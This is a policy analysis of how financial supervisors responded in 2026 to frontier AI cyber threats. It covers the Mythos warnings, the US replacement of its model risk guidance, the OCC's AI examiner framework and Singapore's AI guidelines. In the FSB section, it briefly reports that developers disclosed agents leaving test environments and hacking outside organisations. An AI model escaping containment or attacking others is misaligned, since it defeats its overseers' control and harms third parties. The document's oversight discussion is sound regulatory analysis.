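| 7 April | 0 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Precautions, at a closed meeting |
| 29 April | 22 | Canada's bank supervisor | Attention to a shrinking window for fixing flaws, in an email |
| 30 April | 23 | Australia's bank and insurance supervisor | Action, with a threat of enforcement |
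| 8 May | 31 | Australia's securities supervisor | Urgent action |
| 15 May | 38 | British authorities | Action, without new expectations |
| 19–20 May | 42–43 | Basel Committee | Nothing: members "took note" |
| 25 May | 48 | IOSCO | Vigilance and early repairs |
| 1 June | 55 | FSB members' meeting | Little beyond a reminder about fixing flaws |
| 2 June | 56 | Hong Kong's bank and securities supervisors | Vigilance and a list of actions |
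| 7 July | 91 | European Systemic Risk Board | Stronger defences |
| 31 July | 115 | The three EU supervisory authorities | Adjusted controls, as encouragement |
| 28 August | 143 | FSB chair | Better recovery, from firms and their suppliers |

Half of a group made up of the United States, Canada, Australia, Britain, Hong Kong and the EU had sent firms a written warning no later than 15 May, 16 days after the Canadian email and 38 days after the American meeting. Supervisors were much slower in every other case in the record. The comparison makes supervisors look somewhat faster than they are, because all six are rich jurisdictions with large staffs, and because we can't tell from a list of authorities that gave warnings how many others stayed silent.

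The warnings were also easy to issue. In a joint statement, which Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) dates to 15 May, the FCA (Britain's Financial Conduct Authority), the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms that they "need to take action", but added in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Australia's bank and insurance supervisor, APRA, likewise said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". The British authorities and APRA could rely on their existing rules on operational resilience and information security. A supervisor in a country without such rules could have copied the warning quickly, but would have had little to enforce.

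### Action or vigilance

APRA was the most forceful. In its letter, APRA (2026) named Mythos, told firms to fix known flaws promptly and test their security, and said it would pursue enforcement where appropriate against those that failed to manage AI risks. In late 2025 it had examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees and found that their schedules for fixing flaws did not consistently match the speed of the threat. Most of the work behind the letter came before Mythos, which may explain how APRA could publish such a detailed one so soon, on 30 April.

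A week later the securities supervisor, ASIC, published its own letter. ASIC commissioner Simone Constant said that firms' preparedness varied widely (Claims Journal, 2026).

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) sent its warning by private email to the technology and security chiefs of the largest lenders. The public learned of it only in July, through access-to-information rules, according to The Next Web's *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*. OSFI told Reuters, in a statement that Retail Banker International reprinted, that it looks at how firms manage a technology's risks and not at the technology itself. Private email can let a supervisor act quickly and speak candidly, but other supervisors can't copy the text until they have seen it.

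In Britain, a group of major financial institutions convened by the Bank of England concluded on 22 April that the industry was "prepared" (Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026)). Just over three weeks later, the authorities warned that firms that had underinvested in basic security would become increasingly exposed. Both statements could be true if the large firms were ready and others were not. But the first is the industry's assessment of itself, and neither included test results.

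A circular from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), both reminds banks to stay vigilant and lists what they must do. They should assume that attacks will become faster and more frequent, check whether their defences still suffice, review their recovery plans and include their suppliers. Banks that had decided against keeping an extra, separate backup of their data should reconsider. The securities supervisor issued a parallel circular on the same day, according to Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

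The HKMA also announced a new testing framework, under which banks will practise responding to a break-in that has already succeeded. It planned a first run with selected institutions for late 2026. This is the measure in these warnings most likely to give supervisors information that firms do not already provide about themselves.

The international committees asked for less. In May the Basel Committee's members "took note" of developments in AI and their implications for banks' cyber security, according to the newsletter of the industry association GFMA (2026). IOSCO published a set of AI supervision tools on 25 May (Central Bank of Ireland, *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey*, 2026). In the press release, reprinted by Mondo Visione, IOSCO said firms should "remain vigilant" and take "timely, proactive steps" to find and fix weaknesses. Investment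 Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* adds that IOSCO was still examining how its own AI work should deal with such attacks. In June the FSB (2026) reported its members' view that the new models might sharply increase cyber risks.

The EU took longest to publish something in writing. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the whole financial system, issued its warning on 25 June and published it 12 days later (A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026)). The ESRB acknowledged in its supporting analysis, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), that there was little data on how frontier AI models perform in the real world, but the available evidence suggested that they could find large numbers of flaws, many of them serious.

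By then the ECB had written to the large banks it supervises, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) notes. At the end of July, the three EU authorities for banking, securities and insurance issued a joint statement encouraging firms to adjust their controls for prevention, detection and management, partly to keep supervision consistent across the EU, according to EIOPA's *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026). Those firms had already been bound by DORA for 18 months, so the time between Hong Kong's circular and the European texts may matter less than it seems.

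Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote the last warning on the list as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) was published on 31 August, after AI developers had disclosed that their own agents had left test environments and hacked outside organisations. Bailey wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, according to *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026). The FSB's press release (FSB, 2026) said he also called on authorities to support the safe release of AI models. That request at least concerns the companies that build the models, but the finance ministers who received it do not supervise those companies through their financial regulators.

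In October Bailey wrote to the G20 again. This time he called for "continued vigilance" and presented the FSB's finished list of AI practices (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*).

### Did they copy each other?

Canada, Australia and Britain all acted before IOSCO or the FSB did, so they were not following a text from either body. The similar wording is weak evidence that supervisors copied each other. APRA, the HKMA and the British authorities all used the phrase "step change", and IOSCO, the ESRB and Bailey all wrote about the "speed" and "scale" of attacks, but they were reacting to the same model and had probably read the same announcements about it.

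The supervisors were certainly in touch. Mythos was a main topic on the sidelines of the IMF's April meetings, and Canadian bankers met their regulators shortly after the American meeting. The warnings were most likely similar because supervisors who already talked to each other and had similar rules were responding to the same shock. The British statement still reflects the five tasks from 2014, with headings for identification, protection, and response and recovery. The earlier convergence on cyber rules probably contributed more to the similarity than any copying during those weeks.

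### What changed at the firms

It is too early to know whether the warnings prevented any attack. The most detailed follow-up comes from Australia, where the supervisors APRA and ASIC held nine meetings in June and July with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. They reported in *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) that boards were paying more attention, and that for many of them Anthropic's own announcement had been the turning point. Two or three months after some of the bluntest letters on the list, participants said that the industry still had to move "from awareness of frontier AI risk to action".

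The supervisors also listed what would count as evidence of preparation, such as tested backups, decisions made before a crisis about who may shut a system down, and fixing flaws "within acceptable timeframes". They did not say how many days would be acceptable, and neither did APRA in its letter, the British authorities or the HKMA, although the danger they describe is that attackers now need less time than defenders. A single number could be wrong for many systems, and rushed repairs can cause new failures, a risk that Bailey and the British authorities mention. But without any number, examiners have to argue each case, and outsiders cannot tell whether firms are getting faster.

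Some authorities did not ask firms to do anything. In late October the Dubai Financial Services Authority and a research group published *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper on how banks can control AI agents and recover from attacks. The authority stated that the paper did not create or signal any supervisory requirement.

Firms also can't install a patch until the software's maker has written it. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for European authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

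## The US guidance on model risk and its 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, ten days after the closed meeting about Mythos, American bank supervisors withdrew guidance that other countries had used as a template for supervising banks' models, including AI models. The 2011 guidance covered model risk, the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve, which called it SR 11-7, wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017.

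All three agencies issued the replacement, SR 26-2. It does not cover generative AI (which produces text, code, images or other content) or agentic AI (which plans and carries out tasks with some independence). Supervisors in Canada, Britain and Japan still had guidance copied from the version that the US agencies had replaced.

### What supervisors asked for in 2011

In 2000, the OCC published a bulletin on testing models. The 2011 guidance went further and covered models from first design to retirement. It applied to almost any quantitative method that turns data into estimates. According to the consultancy Management Solutions, the guidance set no minimum bank size and did not expressly exclude spreadsheets or systems that follow fixed rules.

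Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which credit card customers will default. The bank first lists the model in an inventory of all the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. The developers record their data, assumptions and tests in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to follow. People who did not build the model, and who gain nothing from its approval, then validate it. They check whether the theory makes sense, test the model on customers whose data was not used to build it, and compare it with other methods.

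Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happens. If the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 customers will default, the bank expects 200 defaults. Assuming that customers default independently, chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 30. If 300 default, the bank has to find out whether the model is faulty or the economy has changed. The agencies also wanted banks to review every model at least once a year. The board and senior managers were to set the policy for all this, and internal auditors were to check that staff followed it.

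The agencies called the central idea "effective challenge". A validator needs the skill to find a flaw, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the bank to get it fixed. A junior analyst who finds a serious error in the head trader's preferred model may have the skill and independence but not the standing.

The process soon failed at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012 the bank approved a new value-at-risk model for its investment office, whose staff ran it partly by copying figures between spreadsheets. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which probably made the rate look half as volatile as it was. The bank's reviewers missed the error when they approved the model. The office's traders lost about $6 billion that year, for several reasons besides the model, and in January 2013 the OCC issued an order that listed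 weak model risk management among the bank's failings.

So the guidance had some force, at least after a large loss. No one knows how many bad models it stopped, because banks don't publish the models they reject.

### Twelve years to reach half of the G7

Other supervisors took up the American approach slowly, including some in the United States.

| Published | Supervisor | Text | Time after SR 11-7 |
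|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | US housing finance supervisor | Guidance for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and for the Federal Home Loan Banks | 2 years 7 months |
| June 2017 | FDIC | Adoption of SR 11-7 | 6 years 2 months |
| September 2017 | Canada's OSFI | Guideline E-23, for banks and other deposit-takers | 6 years 5 months |
| April 2018 | Bank of England | Principles for models used in stress tests | 7 years |
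| November 2021 | Japan's Financial Services Agency | Eight principles, for the most important banks | 10 years 7 months |
| May 2023 | Bank of England | SS1/23, for banks with approved internal capital models | 12 years 1 month |
| September 2025 | Canada's OSFI | Revised E-23, for insurers too, and covering AI | 14 years 5 months |

With SS1/23, Britain became the fourth of the G7 countries to issue guidance on model risk, just over 12 years after the American text. If Britain is counted from its principles on stress tests instead, the G7 reached the halfway point with Japan's text in 2021, still more than ten years after the American one. SS1/23 took effect a year after publication, so it took 13 years for half of the G7 to have such guidance in force. Large banks in the other three countries, France, Germany and Italy, answer to the ECB, which has concentrated on the models that determine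 capital.

None of these texts needed a legislative vote. Supervisors in several of the same countries sent written warnings about Mythos within weeks, so they can act fast when alarmed. On model risk, they had no comparable shock after 2011 and apparently felt no hurry. Even once Canada's revision was under way, OSFI took 22 months to go from a draft in November 2023 to the final text, and it gave firms until 1 May 2027 to comply.

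The wording is fairly good evidence of copying. The British and Japanese supervisors define a model in nearly the same words as the Americans did, and both use the idea of effective challenge. The largest British and Japanese banks also had operations in the United States and had dealt with the American guidance for years, so borrowing it would have been convenient. That doesn't show that any supervisor had evidence the system worked.

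The later texts also went beyond the original. The Bank of England wants each bank to name a senior manager responsible for model risk, and its definition of a model covers outputs that are not numbers, such as text. The American definition covered only methods that produce "quantitative estimates", which fits a credit score much better than a chatbot. OSFI's revised definition explicitly includes AI methods and is broad enough for generative AI. Canada finished that revision before the American agencies withdrew their text, and the American replacement leaves generative AI out.

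### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps much of the earlier guidance's vocabulary, including validation, monitoring, inventories and effective challenge. It differs mainly in which banks and models it covers and how firm its expectations are.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All those under the Federal Reserve and the OCC | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
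| Models | Almost any quantitative method that produces estimates | Complex methods only, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Regular review | Every model at least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, data and changes call for |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Board of directors | Sets the policy and oversees it | Not mentioned among the roles and responsibilities |
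| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Most of the more than 4,000 American banks have far less than $30 billion in assets. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does unusual business. The OCC had already started to loosen its approach for small banks in October 2025. It stressed in *Model Risk Management* (2025) that community banks could decide for themselves how and how often to validate their models.

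The new definition would have been hard to apply at JPMorgan in 2012. The model as a whole was complex enough to count, but the mistake was in simple spreadsheet arithmetic, which the agencies now exclude when it stands alone. A bank might not test such a spreadsheet if it doesn't notice that the spreadsheet is part of a larger model.

The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

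Under the old practice, an examiner who found that nobody independent had tested a bank's mortgage model might have cited the guidance and issued a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that the bank fix the problem. Now the examiner has to argue that leaving the model untested is an unsafe practice in itself, which is easy after the bank has underpriced thousands of mortgages but much harder a year earlier, when testing would do the most good.

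The legal change is smaller than it looks. The OCC's own regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, already barred examiners from issuing such a demand for "non-compliance" with guidance, though they could cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. But Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, writes that examiners long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law. Banks have an interest in saying so. If the firm is right, the OCC's examiners had not been following the OCC's own rule. The new sentence is an instruction to follow it, which could matter more to banks than any of the changes to the definition.

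### Reasons for the change

The agencies said they rewrote the guidance because of 15 years of supervisory experience, complaints and suggestions from the industry, and advances in modelling. They argued that a practice suited to one bank can be wrong for another. The OCC's press release (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and focus examinations on the largest risks.

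A bank with 900 models that reviews each of them every year will spend much of its validators' time on models that hardly matter. If each review takes three days, the bank needs 2,700 working days a year, or about 12 full-time staff, before anyone looks closely at the few models that could cause it to fail. The new guidance lets the bank do little more for an immaterial model than identify it and monitor its performance.

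The same freedom makes it easier to neglect a model that matters, because the bank decides which models are material. Banks' record with internal capital models gives some reason to worry about this. Under the new guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent business need may start using it earlier if it takes precautions. The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous it is "rather than on organizational structure". That is sensible if it lets a small team do good work without a separate department, but less reassuring if the validator reports to the person whose bonus depends on the model.

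The agencies rescinded several other texts at the same time. Those listed in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) include a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, the 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and the OCC's 2021 handbook on model risk for examiners. In that handbook, the OCC had recognised that some AI systems could count as models.

### Leaving AI out

The stated reason for excluding generative and agentic AI is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Three sources told The Daily Record (2026) that the technology was changing far faster than supervisors could learn about it and write rules, so formal guidance might soon be out of date. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on their existing risk frameworks to guide their use of AI.

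Validation as practised since 2011 fits generative AI poorly. Unlike a credit model, a language model may word its answer differently each time it gets the same input, and its mistakes are harder to count than loan defaults. The bank usually rents the language model from a developer that won't disclose its training data and may release a new version a month after the validators have finished. If guidance required the old method, validators could end up writing long reports about a model that is no longer in use.

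Critics did not think these difficulties justified the regulators' silence. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that records, procurement, legal, audit, risk and compliance departments must now all work out how to govern machines that act without being asked. It suggests testing whether a bank can name, without first making a phone call, the one person accountable for each AI agent in a critical process. Many banks would probably fail. The guidance sets no such expectation for agents, though the British rule on a responsible senior manager comes closer to doing so.

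Under the same footnote that excludes these systems, a bank's general risk management should guide how it controls them. Stanley (2026) argued in June, in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, that banks still have to face the risks when supervisors decline to write definitive guidance. Careful banks will therefore do roughly what they would have done anyway, but careless ones can cite the exclusion to justify doing less.

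A technology's novelty is a better reason to issue short, general guidance than to issue none. The Canadian and British supervisors faced the same technology and kept it within the scope of their guidance. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools they could use to make sure these systems operate safely.

The agencies promised to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, in a request for information "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have published it. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) described generative AI as still outside the federal guidance in September, five months after the promise. A request would only collect opinions, and the agencies did not issue joint guidance on AI after asking the public similar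 questions in March 2021.

### The states go first

State bank supervisors acted on AI before the federal agencies did. On 16 September 2026, 152 days after SR 26-2, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a resource to help state examiners assess AI. It covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. These nonbanks include mortgage lenders and money transfer companies, many of which no federal bank supervisor examines.

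Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the playbook gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and tiers for sorting uses of AI by risk. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, but most of the largest, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, have national charters and are supervised by the OCC instead.

Suppose a state-chartered bank with $2 billion in assets uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans. The federal guidance doesn't cover this chatbot, both because the bank is small and because the chatbot is generative AI. A state examiner with the playbook can now ask who approved the chatbot, what it may discuss and how the bank checks its answers. But examiners "may" use these materials, so the effect depends on whether each state uses them and whether its examiners know enough to judge the bank's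 replies.

A week later, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general wanted more than that. They were asking Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance over the course of the year.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. An executive order of September 2026 made "super intelligence" the US administration's name for all AI, and the term does not imply a system beyond human ability. The OCC says that SR 26-2 still covers older kinds of AI and that the framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI. The agencies had called these newer kinds too novel for guidance 201 days earlier.

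The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six pillars.

| Pillar | What an examiner would want to know | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What may the system do? | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if it gets something wrong? | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What stops unsafe or unauthorised actions? | Human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
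| Oversight | Who monitors it, and who is accountable? | Governance and accountability, human control, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Can the bank contain a failure and keep working? | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence is there that the controls work? | Testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

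Human control and cybersecurity appear under two pillars each, so the table has 18 entries.

Much of the list would be familiar to a model validator from 2011. The more useful parts deal with systems that take actions. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down before launch what a system is for, what it is not for, who may start it, which data it can reach, which actions it could take and when a person must step in. An examiner can compare these limits with the system's actual permissions. If the bank's document restricts an agent to reading customer addresses but the agent's account can also change them, the examiner has found a fault without judging the quality of any model.

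The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", a person watches the system and can interrupt it. The OCC suggests that banks consider the volume of work when choosing between them. An employee who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. The bank can truthfully report that a human approved every decision, but approvals made at that pace may provide little control.

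The framework also extends to AI that the bank does not own. Customers may soon send their own agents to a bank's website or telephone line, and a bank may plan for how its systems will handle them. For rented models, the OCC recognises that validation must allow for frequent updates and varying answers. Morrison Foerster writes that the older principles "may be instructive" for these systems, so the OCC has in effect restored part of the 2011 approach as advice.

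### Consequences before sophistication

The OCC suggests that a bank match its controls to the damage a system could do. It says the bank may classify a use by its consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

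An invented example shows how this could work for two other systems, using some of the factors that the OCC lists.

| Factor | Advanced language model that drafts loan summaries for staff | Simple agent that freezes suspicious accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the action? | An employee, after reading the draft | The agent |
| Cost of a mistake | Usually a few minutes of editing | A customer cannot pay the rent |
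| Can the bank reverse it? | Yes, before anyone relies on it | The freeze, yes, but perhaps not the harm |
| Technical sophistication | High | Low |
| Level of control it calls for | Lower | Higher |

This is an improvement on sorting systems by how they work. The account-freezing agent would probably fall outside SR 26-2 because it is agentic and follows fixed rules, so an examiner who relied only on the definition of a model would spend the visit on the wrong system.

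The classification can still go wrong. If the employee in the first column stops reading the summaries and just approves the loans they favour, the language model is effectively making the lending decision, even though the bank's paperwork is unchanged. The OCC suggests that banks reassess a use after a material change, but this would catch the problem only if somebody noticed that the employee's habits had changed. Banks also classify their own uses, so the temptation to rate a risk too low remains. The OCC's method for setting the tiers is illustrative and does not bind banks to any of them.

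### A framework without expectations

The OCC insists that the framework creates no new expectations for banks and no enforceable standards. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not even expected to use it to assess themselves. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to define a separate appetite for AI risk, meaning a statement of how much of it they will accept. (Among the things a board may do, according to Morrison Foerster, is establish one.)

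This document is by its own terms weaker than ordinary guidance, and its verbs are almost all "may" and "could". Banks will surely study it anyway because it shows what examiners are likely to ask, as Morrison Foerster tells its clients. The 2011 guidance was not law either, and if Davis Polk is right about how examiners treated it, a bank would be unwise to assume that the list of 16 topics will stay optional.

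Whether that would be good depends on what examiners do with the answers. The framework sets no required error rate and no penalty for missing one, and it gives the OCC no new power over the companies that build the models. But it could lead an examiner to find an agent with excessive permissions, and the OCC could then act under its general power over unsafe practices. Examiners have not yet had enough time to produce a record of such cases.

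The OCC also disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a person had reviewed, edited and approved it. Drafting with AI could affect how rules spread. If AI reduces the work of drafting, a small supervisor may have less need to borrow foreign rules. But supervisors who ask similar models for a first draft could end up with similar texts even if none has read the others' rules, and a researcher comparing the wording would find it very hard to tell this from copying.

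It is already hard to tell in this case whether the OCC borrowed from the states. The state playbook and the OCC framework both support examiners and sort uses by risk, and the OCC published 49 days after the states. But the OCC may have been drafting for months by then, and both may have drawn on older texts about model risk that every American examiner knows.

### Copies without an original

Withdrawing the American guidance did not change the guidance in other countries. SS1/23, the Japanese principles and E-23 rest on the authority of the supervisors who issued them, and banks in those countries still have to satisfy their own examiners. An American bank whose London subsidiary has approved capital models also has to meet the British principles there. Such a bank may find it cheaper to keep one system for the whole group than to run a separate, lighter one in New York, so the foreign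 copies may preserve some of the original's effect on the largest American banks. They don't affect American banks with no foreign business.

No foreign supervisor is known to have followed the American change. Campbell (2026) reported in July that Bowman was working with other regulators around the world to emphasise innovation in banking, including AI. Her efforts might eventually persuade some of them to copy SR 26-2, but they are not evidence that any has. Less than eight months have passed since the change, and the quickest foreign supervisor in the table took more than six years to adopt the original guidance.

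Supervisors who adopted the 2011 approach mainly because it was the American standard, rather than because they found it useful, now have a reason to reconsider it, and their banks can complain that American rivals face lighter requirements. OSFI will probably provide the first good evidence of whether other supervisors will follow the American withdrawal, because its revised guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers the AI that the American agencies excluded. If OSFI postpones that date or exempts generative AI, and refers to the American change in doing so, the withdrawal will have begun to spread as the original guidance did.

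## Singapore's AI guidelines and the global texts of 2026

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), a central bank that also supervises the country's whole financial sector, issued guidelines covering every kind of AI on 7 October 2026. It was finishing them in the months when American agencies were leaving generative AI out of their guidance on model risk. Meanwhile, one of MAS's deputy managing directors was leading the FSB's work on a list of AI practices for financial firms everywhere. The MAS and FSB texts have a lot in common. The FSB may have borrowed from Singapore, or the texts may be similar only because they cover the same technology.

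### The first AI principles

MAS had been early once before, in November 2018, when it published 14 principles for firms that use AI and data analytics to make decisions. It drew them up with the industry and grouped them under fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, so people usually call them the FEAT principles.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants over 30 but 45% of younger ones. Under the first principle, the lender should not systematically disadvantage a group unless it can justify doing so, perhaps by showing that younger borrowers defaulted more often. Under other principles, the lender should check the model regularly and provide a way to appeal. But MAS did not say how large a gap would be too large, or ask anyone outside the lender to check the justification.

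Other authorities published their own texts over the next three years.

| Date | Authority | Main headings |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | MAS | Fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency |
| July 2019 | Dutch central bank | Soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills, transparency |
| November 2019 | Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Governance, design and development, monitoring and maintenance |
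| September 2021 | IOSCO | Responsible senior managers, testing and monitoring, skills, outside suppliers, disclosure, data quality |
| November 2021 | Japan's Financial Services Agency | Principles on model risk, including governance, validation, outside suppliers and internal audit |

The Dutch may not have copied Singapore, even though their list came out eight months later and contains all four of Singapore's headings. Fairness, transparency and accountability were on almost every list of AI principles at the time, including the one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in May 2019.

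Japan issued no separate AI principles in these years. Its nearest equivalent was its guidance on model risk, which it had based on the American text of 2011. The Hong Kong principles also resemble that text in places, calling for rigorous validation before use, regular reviews afterwards and records that an auditor can follow. So supervisors were already drawing on both general AI ethics and the older practice of checking banks' models. All five authorities also expected firms to take responsibility for systems they bought.

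### Guidelines for every firm and every kind of AI

After reviewing how banks managed their AI models in 2024, MAS published draft guidelines on 13 November 2025 and took comments until the end of January. The final text came less than 11 months after the draft, about half the time Canada's supervisor took to finish its revised guideline on model risk. However, Singapore took almost eight years to move from the FEAT principles to detailed expectations.

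MAS meant the new guidelines to complement the FEAT principles, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. They apply to all financial institutions and to all AI, including generative AI and AI agents, as Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records. The American guidance of April 2026 covers a much narrower range of both institutions and AI.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations:

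- Firms should strengthen their oversight of AI risks and make clear who is accountable.
- They should identify, assess and manage those risks throughout a system's life.
- They should manage the risks of AI that other companies supply.
- They should apply all this in proportion to their own risks.

The first expectation falls on the board and senior managers, who should also set the firm's appetite for AI risk, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. (The OCC, by contrast, tells American banks that they need no separate appetite for AI risk.)

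CNA reported in *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) that a firm is accountable for any AI used in the services it delivers, even if another company developed or runs it. If a bank rents a chatbot and the developer changes the underlying model, the bank is still responsible for what the chatbot tells customers. This gives the bank a reason to demand notice of changes, but it doesn't give MAS any authority over the developer, and a small insurer may not have much bargaining power with a large AI company.

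A firm that ignores MAS guidelines commits no offence, but MAS can count that against the firm in its risk assessment. The law firm Linklaters, in *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, called the November draft generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but expected that firms would need "major compliance uplift exercises" to meet its detailed controls.

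### Testing a system on the people it might fail

Testing was among the most detailed parts of the draft, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS proposed that firms test systems for performance, stability, fairness and robustness, and look at results for separate groups of customers as well as overall.

An invented example shows why the separate results matter. A bank tests a system that checks identity documents on 1,000 genuine customers.

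| Customers | Number tested | Wrongly rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a local identity card | 900 | 30 | 96.7% |
| With a foreign passport | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

The system turns away one in five customers with a foreign passport, but a bank that reported only the overall figure of 95% might never notice. Under the second test, the bank must still decide whether 80% is good enough for these customers.

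For high-risk AI, the draft also called for independent validation and for records that would let an auditor reproduce the results. After launch, a firm would watch for changes in the system's behaviour, set early-warning triggers and be able to switch the system off. The firm would also decide which updates were significant enough to require revalidation.

A bank that followed the American guidance of 2011 would recognize most of this. The off switch matters more now, because an AI agent can do damage while someone is still arranging a review. Results are also harder to reproduce, because a bank can rerun its own credit model on last year's data but may have no access to last year's version of a language model it rents. The extra validation applies only if the system counts as high-risk, which gives firms the familiar incentive to rate their own systems' risk too low.

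### An extra year for the controls

The final guidelines give firms more time than the draft did. In November 2025 MAS proposed a single 12-month transition period, according to Linklaters. The final guidelines take effect in two stages.

| Date | What firms should have in place |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | Oversight, and systems for managing AI risk (Sections 3 and 4) |
| 7 October 2028 | Controls over each system's life cycle, and the necessary skills and capacity (Sections 5 and 6) |

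The order makes sense because a bank can't decide which systems need the most testing until it knows what it has and how much harm each could do. But testing and monitoring, the parts most likely to reveal a faulty system, come last. In early 2028 a bank could meet the new expectations by having a policy, an accountable manager and a list of risky systems, even if it had not yet tested those systems as MAS wants. Its older duties to manage risk would still apply.

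Firms could start before the deadline, because MAS and a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies had already produced a handbook in March 2026 on putting the guidelines into practice. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) notes that the toolkit containing the handbook covers traditional, generative and agentic AI. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* treats the toolkit and the draft guidelines as the two most important recent documents on AI in Singapore's financial sector.

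Firms know their own systems better than MAS does, so it is reasonable to ask them how to test an AI model. Asking them also means that some of the firms MAS examines helped describe what good testing looks like.

### What MAS left for 2027

The guidelines already apply to AI agents, but Tan reported that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what additional guidance for agents would be useful. In a speech at the Singapore FinTech Festival in November, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, also discussed how to enable safe agents (Chia (2026), in *Advancing the Future of Finance*).

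MAS could start from a white paper on how to control agents while they are working. It published the paper with financial and technology firms in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Agents increasingly act faster than a person can follow, so the paper proposes automatic checkpoints that verify and record each proposed action before the agent takes it, to keep the action within limits the firm has set.

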